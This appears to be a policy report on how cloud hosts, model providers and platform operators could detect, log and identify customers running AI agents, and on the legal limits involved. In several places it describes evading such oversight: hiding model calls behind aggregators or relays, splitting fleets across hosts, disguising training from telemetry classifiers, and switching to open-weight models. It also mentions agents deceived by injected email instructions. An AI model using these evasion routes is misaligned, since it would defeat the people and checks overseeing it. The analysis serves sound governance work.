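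By then, however, someone has already been harmed, and an agent can do a lot of harm before anyone complains. Some harms never produce a complaint. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and makes the final decision. If it were biased, individual applicants might not notice, and the pattern might become clear only across many companies. Incident reports are also of little use if the host has no records from before the incident, so this trigger works only if hosts routinely keep some records on all customers.

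*Beyond Training* draws two lessons from other industries. Authorities that collect reports of side effects from medicines receive many minor ones and a few that require a rapid response, so a reporting system for agents would need a way to identify the urgent reports. In aviation, investigators are separate from both airlines and regulators, and the paper recommends keeping incident reporting separate from liability. Otherwise, a host that expects a fine for every problem it discloses has a reason not to look for problems.

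### Whether to concentrate on large deployments

Chan and colleagues favour focusing on large deployments because a customer with a vast number of agents can have a large effect. Agents built on the same model may also share its faults. If one of the retailer's agents can be tricked into giving refunds to strangers, probably all ten thousand can, and criminals could exploit them at the same time. Large deployments are also easier to find because they use a lot of computing power and are usually cheapest to run in the cloud.

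The burden would also be modest. A $39 identity check is a trivial expense for a customer renting more than a thousand AI chips. Heim and colleagues point out that customers on this scale are mostly companies, and privacy laws such as the EU's generally protect information about companies less strictly than information about individuals. Chan and colleagues warn that because a handful of compute providers dominate the market, monitoring all their users would amount to monitoring much of society. A rule for large deployments would avoid most of that monitoring.

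The objection is that the burglar needs very little computing. An agent working at the rate in the example would process 24 million tokens in a day and use about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 could supply in under four hours. That may be enough to break into a company's network or empty a bank account. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in autumn 2025. The group gained its advantage by organising an existing model well and did not have to train its own.

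Some kinds of misuse do consume a lot of inference, which supporters of large-scale triggers could cite in their defense. One example from Goemans and colleagues is searching software for weaknesses, where more computing lets an agent examine more code and test more attacks. A cloud provider might notice the surge, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that it would be unusual enough to stand out, or would remain so. The comparison with the retailer supports their doubt, since a hacker with a hundred agents would use only 1 percent as much computing. As more businesses run large fleets, a hundred agents will look increasingly ordinary.

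The number of agents is also a poor measure of what each one can do. Ten thousand agents that arrange dental appointments are probably less dangerous than one that controls a power station. The case for triggers based on scale is strongest for accidents that spread through many copies of the same agent. It is weak for deliberate attacks, because the attacker can choose to run only a few agents.

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think that signals would be more useful in combination. If a filter flags a customer's requests as possibly dangerous and the customer's use of inference jumps at the same time, the two together might justify inspecting particular logs, unless the activity fits the legitimate business of a customer whose identity the provider has verified. A security firm that tests its clients' networks would trigger the same alarms as an attacker, and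 a verified identity would help the provider tell them apart. But they concede that nobody has studied in depth whether this would be technically, legally or commercially feasible. It would also work better for model providers than for the host of a five-dollar server, which has no requests to filter and no inference to measure.

Checking agents where they act could also reach small ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and other services could refuse agents that carry no identifier from a trusted source. This check would apply to an agent of any size on any host, including the customer's own hardware in case D. It would do little against an agent that poses as a human user or breaks in, as the burglar's does.

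They also suggest an approach that needs no threshold. When an agent causes harm, the law could reduce its operator's liability if the operator had used identifiers and other visibility measures. Operators of every size would then have a reason to adopt these measures, and hosts would not have to decide which customers were large or dangerous. The incentive would work on the retailer, which has assets to lose and which a court can locate, but not on a burglar who expects never to be identified.

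A government could use several triggers at once and assign each to the company best placed to apply it. Hosts that rent out AI chips could ask large customers how they supervise their agents. Model providers could check the customers of their most capable models, and every host could keep basic records and respond to complaints. The retailer would face questions from its chip host before anything went wrong. The burglar would face questions only from his model provider, or after his first victim complained. He could avoid the model provider's checks by moving to an open-weight model on rented chips, as in case C. His single agent would be far below any threshold for large deployments, so the chip host would question him only after a complaint.

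## What a cloud host can see of an agent workload

Most possible triggers for a duty depend on the host noticing something, such as the size of a customer's fleet or the presence of an agent. The third premise of the argument for customer checks is that the host can tell what is running on its machines.

A host can usually see much more than it chooses to look at. In case A, where the scaffold runs on a cheap rented server, that server is normally a virtual machine, a portion of a physical computer that the host divides among customers with a program called a hypervisor. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that a cloud company that controls the hypervisor can read an agent's accumulated context in plain text. The company could copy the agent's notes, passwords and latest instructions, but it ordinarily doesn't. It keeps the records it needs to bill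 customers and maintain its machines, and if nobody was watching when an agent did harm, investigators will find only those records.

### What hosts already record

Heim and colleagues listed the data available to compute providers, drawing on conversations with large and small companies and on their privacy policies.

| Kind of data | Examples | Do hosts already collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
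|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data | Type of machine, hours of use | Yes | Hardly |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Only by running the job less efficiently |
| Machine measurements | Activity of chip cores, memory bandwidth | Some do | Only by running the job less efficiently |
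| Content | Code, data, model settings | No | The host does not normally inspect it |

They had large AI projects in mind, but a host holds the first two kinds of data on every customer, however small. A host can learn little about an agent from its billing data. If the freelance translator rents the modest machine that DigitalOcean recommends for OpenClaw and leaves it on for six months, her bill looks just like that of a customer with a small website. In case C, where the customer rents AI chips for both scaffold and model, the bill is more informative, because few people rent eight H100s for other work, such as graphics or scientific computing.

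Cloud companies also keep management logs, which record changes to an account, such as starting a server or creating a new password for a program. *Beyond Training* describes two such systems, Amazon's CloudTrail and Google's Cloud Audit Logs. Google always records administrative changes, but the customer has to switch on the separate log of who read or altered data. A host could use a management log to spot an agent renting more servers for itself, because each order would appear with its time and the credentials used. But the host could not tell from the log whether the orders came from an agent or from one of the many ordinary programs that add servers when a website gets busy. The log would be more useful if the host sold a ready-made OpenClaw installation, because the order would then include the program's name.

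### Processor and memory use

An agent alternates between waiting for its model and running tools, which leaves a pattern in its use of the machine. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this pattern in *AgentCgroup* by having the coding tool Claude Code work on 144 software engineering tasks. They ran each task in its own container, a sealed-off environment on a shared machine, and recorded processor and memory use every second.

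The agent occupied about 185 megabytes of memory while it waited. When the model ran on Anthropic's servers, as in case A, the agent used an average of 13 percent of one processor core. When the agent ran software tests or installed a package, its memory use jumped to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, then fell back a second or two later. In the tasks that used Anthropic's model, tool calls took up 28.5 percent of the time but accounted for 98.5 percent of the large jumps in memory.

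A host would struggle to recognise agents by this pattern because the size of a jump depends on what the tool does. Searching through files added about 5 megabytes, while the tests for one medical-imaging program needed 4 gigabytes. An agent that only answers email might show hardly any jumps, whereas a human programmer who ran those tests on a rented server would produce the same jumps as Claude Code. Claude Code also varied between runs of the same task. When Zheng and colleagues gave it one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and wrote a different solution each time.

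Other kinds of agent may look different. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that one earlier study identified the processor as a major bottleneck for agents while Zheng and colleagues identified memory, and that the two had measured different kinds of agents in different ways. Hosts also tend to see less than these researchers did. A host that averages its readings over five minutes would smooth out a two-second jump, and it usually cannot tell from outside a virtual machine how the customer's programs share the memory.

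### Network traffic in case A

In case A, a server host's best evidence is the list of addresses the server connects to. All the traffic passes through the host's network, so even when the contents are encrypted, the host can record where each connection goes, when, and how much data it carries. If a server contacts Anthropic's or OpenAI's model service every few seconds, some program on it is using a model.

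That program need not be an agent. An online shop might have a program that asks a model to describe each new product. The shop's server and the translator's OpenClaw server look much alike to the host. Both are small, idle most of the time, and regularly exchange encrypted messages with a model provider.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied a similar problem on company laptops, where IT departments want to find agents that employees have installed without permission. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. Anyone who looks only at behaviour, such as which programs start other programs and when they use the network, cannot tell the two apart.

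Researchers tested ways to detect agents on one Windows workstation, running 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI components and 9 ordinary workloads five times each. They first tried two simple behavioural rules. One flagged any script that held an encrypted connection to the outside and also started a shell, the program that carries out typed commands. The other applied the same test to all programs. Both rules wrongly flagged every ordinary workload that resembled an agent. The researchers' program, Agent Detector, also checked whether the remote address belonged to a known AI service, using a catalogue of 184 entries. It flagged none of these lookalikes and detected each agent in most of its five runs.

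A server host in case A has only half of the information that Agent Detector used. It can see the remote address but not whether the program then starts a shell, because that happens inside the customer's virtual machine. Canale and Soulis's detector also missed agents inside a virtual machine, even though it ran with full administrative rights on the laptop. They stress that a connection to a model provider shows that a program calls a model, but not that it acts on the answers. On this evidence, a host can identify the servers that call a model, but it cannot reliably distinguish the translator's agent from the shop's product descriptions.

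Some agents would not appear on the first list. Many model services sit behind a content delivery network, whose addresses they share with unrelated websites. In the laptop tests, Agent Detector could attribute such a connection only during the one to five minutes that Windows remembered the name it had looked up. Customers can also reach models through an aggregator, which resells many providers' models, or through a relay, a private server that forwards requests under a name the customer chooses. In most agent software, switching to either takes one setting. Customers can therefore hide their agents easily, and some may do so unintentionally by using an aggregator for convenience.

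Traffic volume does little to help a cloud host recognize an agent. A token is about four characters of English, so an agent that sends its model a record of 50,000 tokens at each step uploads around 200 kilobytes, and a reply of 500 tokens is about 2 kilobytes. A thousand steps a day would add up to roughly 200 megabytes, about the size of five minutes of high-definition video. A steady flow of data to a single address is somewhat unusual for a website, but backup programs produce it too.

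The timing and size of messages may be more revealing. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded encrypted traffic between users and 50 online agents and trained a classifier on the number and size of the data packets in each short interval. An agent that draws a diagram, for instance, produces a burst of text, a single large request, and then a long silence. The classifier correctly identified the agent 86.7 percent of the time and which of five kinds of activity, such as searching or running code, was under way 94.1 percent of the time.

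Zhang and colleagues measured traffic between a person and a finished agent, while the server host in case A sees traffic from the scaffold to the model and to the tools. That traffic should also have a rhythm, because each tool call follows a reply from the model, and Canale and Soulis accept that a better detector might exploit it. But Zhang and colleagues collected examples from each of the 50 agents by writing prompts that made it use its main functions. A host would need similar examples from thousands of privately modified scaffolds, as well as from the shops and chatbots it wanted to rule out.

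Zhang and colleagues could also guess a person's occupation from the combination of agents the person used over time. For 49 real users, the classifier's first three guesses included the right one of 12 occupational groups 69.1 percent of the time. This suggests a privacy risk, since a host that analysed its customers' traffic closely enough to find agents might also learn a good deal about the customers without reading the content of the traffic.

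### Telling training from inference in case C

A company that rents out AI chips can take much more detailed measurements. Heim and colleagues proposed using them in three stages to find large training runs.

The host first multiplies the number of chips ordered by their speed and the length of the rental, which gives an upper limit on the computing the customer can have done. A customer below the relevant threshold needs no further attention. For the rest, the host compares measurements of the customer's workload with the usual signs of training. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy, has them exchange data in regular patterns, and sends little to the internet. The load from inference varies more because it depends on incoming requests. Finally, the host compares its conclusion with what the customer has declared and investigates if the two disagree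 or the measurements are unclear.

Heim and colleagues considered it feasible, with reservations, for cloud hosts to classify customers' workloads. They cited classifiers that had reached 95 percent accuracy at recognising AI workloads of ten different designs. But researchers had run most of those workloads themselves on a few types of machine, and real customers vary much more. They thought even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

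In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected that classifying chips' activity by power use would be difficult if a government was trying to cheat. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that no one had yet systematically tested such classifiers against disguised workloads.

Two sets of experiments have since filled part of this gap. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, and sampled them once a second. This does not slow the customer's workload or directly reveal its code or data. Across 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. Disguised training was harder to detect, especially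 when the person disguising it knew how the classifier worked.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and took five-second recordings. From these, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update at the end of each step, which never happens in inference. The study tested only one chip, and a host would have to fit a probe to every machine.

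A probe is useful because software readings are only as trustworthy as whoever controls the software. This is less of a problem when a host monitors a customer's virtual machine, because the host controls the layer underneath. On a "bare-metal" server, the customer controls all the software, and Heim and colleagues note that this makes detailed readings harder for the host to collect. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) observes that current chips offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and explores whether the time a chip takes to do set calculations could reveal how busy it is.

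Even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections when few customers are training models. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier detected 98.9 percent of training but flagged 3.06 percent of other work. If 20 of a host's 1,000 customers were training models, a single check would correctly flag about 20 customers and wrongly flag about 30. The host could reduce false alarms by checking repeatedly or requiring stronger evidence, but with a stricter standard it would miss more training.

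Even a perfect classifier of this kind could not identify agents, because it only separates training from inference. An agent's model performs inference, but so do chatbots, translation services and speech transcription programs. Rahman and Tajdari grouped language models, image recognition and speech transcription in one category because their purpose was to find training. In case C, a host that used their method on a customer with a thousand agents would learn only that the customer was not training a model.

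In case C, the scaffold runs on the same rented machines as the model, so the host could learn more by combining chip measurements with network records. A fleet of agents would open many connections to mail servers, shops and other companies' systems, while a chatbot service mostly receives connections from its users. That difference might be enough for a first guess at which one a customer is running, although a chatbot that searches the web also opens outside connections. Neither set of experiments tested this approach.

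### Numerical precision and split workloads

Numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number, is another possible clue to the type of workload. Nvidia's chips contain counters that can show how many operations they perform at each precision. According to Heim and colleagues, AI work commonly uses lower precision than scientific computing, so the counters help to distinguish the two. They add that few hosts monitor individual customers this closely, and that a customer could disguise training by using unusual number formats, though this would make it less efficient. Precision is a poor way to identify agents, because low-precision inference looks the same whatever the output is used for.

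Precision also affects estimates of how much computing a customer has used. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day at 16 bits and twice as many at 8 bits. A host that knows only how many hours the customer rented the chip could therefore be wrong by a factor of two. Total processing performance, the measure in the November export rule, avoids this problem because it accounts for precision.

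Chip makers could eventually build in meters that customers cannot tamper with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them. The meters would count operations much more reliably than a host can today, but would not show what the operations were for.

The other doubt concerns customers who divide their work among several hosts. In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought this would be very hard for the largest training runs, since a customer might need more than ten providers to stay below a well-chosen threshold at each. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that spreading a run across different clouds is becoming more practical, because new training methods need much less communication between groups of chips. Hosts might detect this by tracking how much data each group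 of chips exchanges and with which addresses, but this would be difficult unless they shared information, and customers could probably mask the pattern. Scher and Thiergart concluded that inspectors enforcing a treaty might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

A fleet of agents would be even harder to notice. An operator can easily divide it among hosts without new methods, and the parts exchange no traffic that the hosts could track.

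### What a model provider sees

In case A, the model provider is the company best placed to recognise an agent. Requests reach it encrypted, but it must decrypt them for the model to answer, and they normally contain the scaffold's list of tools and the results of earlier tool calls. If the translator's agent forwards a client's contract to the wrong person, the provider's systems will have handled the instruction, the model's decision to send the email and the mail program's confirmation.

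The list of tools is a strong sign of an agent but not proof, since a simple chatbot may have a tool for checking the weather. The provider also sees an agent's actions only second-hand. The scaffold runs the tools on the customer's server and reports the results, so a modified scaffold could send false results that the provider could not check directly. A customer could also split a task between two providers, or go through an aggregator, in which case the provider sees the aggregator's account rather than the customer's.

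The provider can later look up only what it has stored. *Beyond Training* surveyed four vendors (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) using their documentation as of 22 May 2026. It examined Amazon in less detail than the others.

OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to look for abuse. Customers can ask for two exceptions. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, which requires OpenAI's approval, the logs leave out the customer's content. Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI also overrides the setting that lets the customer's software save responses on OpenAI's servers. Google's standard tier of abuse monitoring lasts 90 days, alongside the 60-day tier for designated models such as Claude Mythos. Google also offers to log full requests and responses for partner companies' models, but it writes that log to a database the customer owns.

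If a victim takes six weeks to notice a theft, an investigator will find that OpenAI's default logs from the day of the theft have expired, while Google's standard logs still exist. If the customer had Zero Data Retention, the investigator would have no text to consult even the next morning. A log in the customer's own database helps if the customer cooperates, such as a start-up trying to find out which subscriber misused its agents, but a dishonest customer could delete it.

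Even when a customer opts out of storage, the provider still processes each of an agent's requests and can filter or block the model's output as it appears. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have features for this. To charge for usage, all four vendors also count the tokens a customer sends and receives, with separate counts for those the model uses for reasoning and those it rereads from a cache, a temporary store of text already processed. An agent that rereads a growing record at every step would produce a long series of requests with a large cached portion and short replies. A provider might recognise agents by that pattern without keeping any text, although a long conversation with a chatbot produces a similar one.

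### What a managed platform sees

The operator of a managed agent platform, case B, sees more than anyone else because it runs the loop itself and can log every step, as Anthropic does. It knows that an agent is present and does not have to rely on the customer's scaffold to record what happened. Two of the vendors in *Beyond Training* also sign tool calls cryptographically so that they can check that nobody has altered the sequence, but an outside investigator cannot yet verify these signatures independently.

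The operator sees less when the customer runs the sandbox on its own servers. In the case of the misdirected contract, the operator would see the instruction to run a program and the program's output, but it would not see that an email was sent unless the output showed it. The operator also may not know whom the agent serves if the customer is a business like Notion that has its own users.

Operators and model providers can often read the model's reasoning as well, because many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If an agent writes "the owner will not notice" before copying a file, that is a useful warning. *Beyond Training* lists such monitoring as available from three vendors but limited by the well-known problem that written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

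### The vendor survey and full KYC

*Beyond Training* assesses six ways to monitor inference, four of which vendors already offer in some form.

| What the vendor could record | In production? |
|---|---|
| Tokens used by each request | Yes, at all four vendors |
| Cached and reasoning tokens, counted separately | Yes, at all four |
| Region that handled each request | Partly; OpenAI lets eligible customers choose a region but offers no comparable monitoring |
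| Account identity and request logs | Yes, at all four, in varying depth |
| Which parts of the model each request activated | No |
| Energy used by each request | No |

The fifth entry depends on the design of many large models, in which each token passes through only a few specialised parts called experts. A vendor that logged which experts a request used might be able to tell programming from, say, legal advice without storing the text. According to the paper, vendors could offer this within two or three years. It may not protect customers' privacy as well as it seems to, because researchers cited by Gargiulo and Kulp have reconstructed users' text from the choice of experts.

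"In production" means only that a major vendor sells the underlying technology, which does not guarantee that a regulator could rely on the results. For account identity and request logs, *Beyond Training* considered twelve combinations of an adversary's skill and role, with roles such as a dishonest user or a dishonest company deploying a model. The measure was relevant to six of these combinations, and was adequate against two, partly adequate against two and inadequate against two.

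The paper calls the vendors' practice "authenticated account identity" and says that this is not full regulatory KYC. Authentication shows that a request came with a valid credential for an account, but not who opened the account or who is using the credential now. Someone using a stolen key would therefore still be authenticated on every request.

Full KYC would mean verifying every customer and the owners behind each company, whereas Anthropic's privacy policy provides for collecting identity documents and biometric data only in defined circumstances. Model providers watch for abuse and can examine a customer's activity in more detail than a bank can, but they mostly lack a verified person to connect it to. Under the 2024 proposal, a server host would have a verified name for each foreign customer but know little about what the customer's software was doing.

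### Confidential computing

Some customers can use confidential computing to block a host from reading memory that it could otherwise read in principle. The technique uses processor features to encrypt a program's memory while the program runs. The hypervisor still starts and stops the customer's virtual machine, but can read only encrypted data from its memory. Intel and AMD sell processors that protect whole virtual machines this way, and Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to a model running on the chip. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT managers in which 18 percent said their organisations already used confidential computing in production and another 57 percent were testing it.

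In case A, encrypting the memory would change the server host's everyday view very little. The host never routinely read the translator's memory, and it would still see her billing details, her server's connections and the volume of its traffic. But it could no longer inspect the memory after a complaint or a court order. The loss is greater in case C because the model also runs on the host's hardware, so the encrypted memory would contain every prompt and every decision the agents made. A probe on the power cable, like Gargiulo and Kulp's, might still show whether a chip was training.

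An encrypted machine protects only what is inside it, and Forough and colleagues point out that an agent's external storage, its tools and the services it calls typically lie outside. An agent in a confidential virtual machine that uses a commercial model still sends its prompts to the model provider, which can read them. None of the four vendors in *Beyond Training* offers confidential inference through its ordinary model service, though Google and Amazon sell confidential machines for customers' own software.

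Confidential computing could also give a host more information, if the customer cooperated. Through a process called remote attestation, the hardware can issue a signed statement of exactly which software it has loaded. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use this to prove facts about their work without revealing the rest, although no one had fully validated the technique in commercial use when they wrote. For example, a customer could prove that its agents run on a particular scaffold that keeps tamper-proof logs.

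Such a proof is less useful for an agent than for an ordinary program. An ordinary program's behaviour is fixed in its code, so someone who has checked the code knows roughly what it will do. Forough and colleagues observe that the data an agent reads can change its behaviour. Even if a host verified every bit of the scaffold and the model, an instruction hidden in an email could still make the agent go wrong.

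### Scanning for agents from outside

Outsiders can find some agents without the host's help. Scanning companies send requests to addresses across the public internet and identify programs by their replies. Censys used this method in January 2026 to count exposed copies of OpenClaw. It could also see which hosting providers they were on, because each block of addresses belongs to a known company.

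A scan can show that a server is running an agent. The traffic analysis in case A could not, because a server that calls a model could be running anything. A server that replies as OpenClaw does is almost certainly running OpenClaw. With little effort, a host could scan its own addresses and match the results to its customers' accounts to identify by name some customers who are running agents.

But a scan misses any copy kept off the public internet, and criminals have good reason to hide their agents. A home-made scaffold may have no control page, or one that scanners don't recognise. Scans are therefore best at finding careless operators. A host could use the results to warn them that strangers may be able to take over their agents, but not to learn what the agents have been doing.

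For each of the four hosting cases, the table shows what each company can learn from its usual records and from measurements it could take without opening a customer's files. It does not cover whether the company is allowed to use that information.

| Case and observer | Identity | Presence of an agent | The agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: server host | Account holder, if verified | Can see calls to a known model provider; a scan may confirm an agent | Addresses and volumes of traffic only |
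| A: model provider | Account holder, often unverified; possibly an aggregator | Usually clear from the list of tools | Tool requests and the results the scaffold reports, for as long as logs last |
| B: platform operator | Account holder, who may be serving others | Certain | Every model and tool call, but not what happens inside a customer's own sandbox |
| C: chip host | Account holder, if verified | Can recognise inference, but not reliably an agent | Addresses and volumes of traffic only |
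| D: no host | No account to check | Only if a scan finds an exposed copy | Visible only to the services the agent contacts |

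## Legal and contractual limits on inspecting and reporting workloads

The fourth premise of the argument for customer checks is that a server host is allowed to inspect a workload and report what it finds. Banks are allowed to do both because a statute requires it. Cloud hosts have no such statute, so whether they are allowed to depends on their contracts, privacy law and, in the United States, the Constitution. A host may be technically able to read an agent's notes and passwords, for example, but have promised its customer not to.

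### What cloud contracts allow

AWS promises in its customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, not to access or use a customer's content "except as necessary to maintain or provide the Services" or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It also promises not to disclose content to any government or third party unless required by law or such an order, and to notify the customer of the order if it legally can. Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* lets employees access customer data "only as strictly necessary" to follow the customer's instructions. Those instructions include letting Google "provide, secure, and monitor" its services, which gives an engineer some room to investigate an attack coming from a customer's server.

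These promises protect content, but much of what a host knows about an agent is not content. AWS's service terms exclude resource names, tags and permissions from the definition of content. If a customer labels a server "invoice-agent-07", AWS can read the label without accessing content as the contract defines it.

Hosts also reserve the right to investigate abuse. AWS's acceptable use policy bans fraud, spam and attacks on other people's computers, and allows AWS to investigate any suspected violation. Anyone can report a suspected violation through a form, and AWS's Trust & Safety team handles the complaints. Under the service terms, AWS can ask the customer for information to check compliance. If it finds prohibited content, it normally notifies the customer and waits two business days before disabling the content itself, but it can skip the notice if the content is illegal or threatens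 the service. Microsoft gives reasonable notice before suspending a service unless it believes it must act immediately.

The terms for AI services allow closer monitoring. Microsoft may run automated classifiers on its AI services to detect violations, and it holds customers responsible for any agent they build with those services. AWS holds customers responsible for what their users do and requires them to suspend a user immediately if they learn of a violation. A start-up that runs sales agents for 5,000 businesses on AWS is therefore already contractually required to suspend a business that it knows is sending fraudulent invoices.

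AWS's exception for legal compliance would let it report certain agents if a law required hosts to do so, but not if the law only permitted it, because the disclosure would not be necessary to comply. AWS could allow such disclosures by posting a new version of its agreement, but it might lose customers who chose it for its privacy promises.

### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main American statute on what hosts may disclose. It covers companies that offer the public electronic communication services or "remote computing", which means storage or processing over a network. A company that rents out servers fits the second description well. A model provider probably does too, though the drafters did not anticipate such companies.

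The Stored Communications Act does little to stop a provider from looking at what it stores, because the Act's ban on unauthorised access exempts the provider. It mainly limits what the provider may tell others, and it protects content more strongly than records about the customer. The Wiretap Act restricts capturing the contents of messages in transit, but lets a provider do what is necessary to run its service or protect its own rights and property.

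| Information | When the host may volunteer it to the government | What compels disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Content, such as an agent's emails, prompts and files | With consent; in an emergency; to protect the host's own rights or property; if the host came across evidence of a crime inadvertently | In practice, a warrant |
| Basic customer records, such as name, address, payment card, session times and assigned IP address | With consent; in an emergency; to protect the host's own rights or property | A subpoena |
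| Other records, such as a log of the addresses a server contacted | The same as for basic records | A court order based on specific facts, or a warrant |

An emergency means a danger of death or serious physical injury. The exception for inadvertent discovery would rarely help a host that searched for harmful agents, because the host would have found the evidence on purpose. The text of the Act still lets investigators obtain some stored content with a subpoena or court order if they notify the customer. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the government needs a warrant to read a person's email, and large providers now generally insist on a warrant before disclosing content.

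The Act restricts a host from volunteering customer records only when the recipient is the government. A host can give a customer's name to a private company, including the victim of an attack, but not to the FBI unless an exception applies. While the police obtain a subpoena or warrant, they can ask the host to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90.

The Act may also conflict with the 2024 proposal, under which training reports would give customers' names to the Commerce Department without a subpoena. A federal appeals court held in 2011 that the Act protects foreign citizens as well as Americans. The Act has an exception for reports of child sexual abuse material but none for reports on AI, and a provider could argue that Commerce cannot create one by regulation. Congress could settle the matter by passing a KYC statute that includes such an exception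 and gives providers the immunity that banks have when they report.

### Lu's constitutional argument

Congress cannot override the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, or the First, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) argues that some rules for monitoring AI training would violate both. The argument also applies to rules for monitoring agents, because it depends on what a host must inspect rather than what the customer is running.

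The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a host that searches a server for its own reasons does not violate it. But a host that searches because the government requires it may count as a government agent. Courts have drawn this distinction in cases about child abuse images, which federal law requires online companies to report if they find them but not to search for. In 2020 an appeals court held that Google, which scanned files voluntarily, had not acted as a government agent. Lu concludes that the 2024 proposal would pass the same test, since it would require providers to report only what they knew. A duty to search every server for dangerous agents would be much harder to defend, because cloud companies are not known to do this already and could hardly claim an independent business reason for it.

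The government may normally repeat a private party's search without a warrant, but it may not go beyond what that party saw. Appeals courts have split two to two on whether investigators exceed the original search when they view a file that software flagged but no employee opened. If a host's classifier flagged a server as running a malicious agent, the police might therefore still need a warrant to read the files that led to the flag.

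Lu also argues that customers can reasonably expect privacy in data they have encrypted, much as they can in a locked container. The law professor Orin Kerr disputed this in 2001, comparing encryption to writing in a code or foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not protected. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since recognised how much digital data can reveal, for example by requiring a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Courts also disagree about whether customers give up this protection by accepting a company's terms. Lu thinks the large cloud providers' terms may not have that effect, because none tells customers that the company will monitor their content for the police.

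### The banking precedent and its limits

The Fourth Amendment probably would not protect the basic records a cloud provider holds on a customer, such as a name, a card number and hours of machine use. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and report certain transactions, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that a customer had no Fourth Amendment interest in the bank's copies of his cheques and deposit slips, even though the law required the bank to keep them. In 1979 it applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials. Under this rule, the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, as cloud customers do with these details.

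Lu largely accepts this for usage figures and payment records, but not for encrypted content. The Supreme Court has also narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records, even though the phone company held them, because they reveal so much about a person's life and are hard to avoid creating. The Court called its decision narrow and left the banking case in place. A detailed log of an agent's connections might fall somewhere between bank records and location records. Researchers have shown that the pattern of someone's agent traffic can hint at their occupation, so a customer could argue that such a log is closer to location records.

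Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names and show the register to the police on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before complying. It left the duty to keep the register in place. A KYC law for the cloud could probably require hosts to record their customers' names, but it should let them challenge a demand for the records before complying.

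The Fourth Amendment argument is weaker for the foreign customers the 2024 proposal mainly targets, because courts have generally denied the amendment's protection to foreigners abroad who have no substantial connection with the United States. The argument would matter much more if Congress extended the checks to Americans.

Lu expects courts to find that the First Amendment allows the government to require reports of plain facts, such as a customer's name or the amount of computing used. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could serve malicious purposes might face stricter review, because the provider would be stating an uncertain opinion. A duty to report agents that look dangerous would raise the same problem, although banks have long had to decide which transactions look suspicious.

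Lu's most ambitious claim is that the government cannot force a cloud company to build a way around its own encryption, because courts have treated some encryption code as expression and the company would have to contradict its public promises of privacy. The claim is largely untested. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple write software to bypass an iPhone's security, but it got into the phone by other means before the courts resolved the dispute. A 1994 statute weighs against Lu's claim, since it already requires telephone companies to design their networks so that the police can wiretap them. But the statute does not require a company to decrypt messages for which it has no key, and a host has no key when its customer uses confidential computing.

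### Monitoring and identity records in the European Union

EU law separates monitoring from identification more clearly. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act prohibits any general obligation on hosting companies to monitor the information they store or transmit, or "actively to seek facts or circumstances indicating illegal activity". The Act's preamble counts cloud computing as hosting. A member state therefore could not order every host to search its servers for AI agents engaged in crime, but it could order a host to act on a particular server. A host that investigates voluntarily and in good faith does not lose its protection from liability solely for doing so.

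Identity checks are compatible with Article 8. The same Act makes online marketplaces verify the businesses that sell through them and keep the details for six months after the relationship ends. A duty to report customers who rent more than a set number of chips would probably also be compatible, since the host could identify them from its billing records. A duty to watch all customers' traffic for signs of crime would probably conflict with Article 8. The EU could write an exception into a later law, but the courts might strike it down. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice rejected an order that would have made an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, partly because of the customers' fundamental rights.

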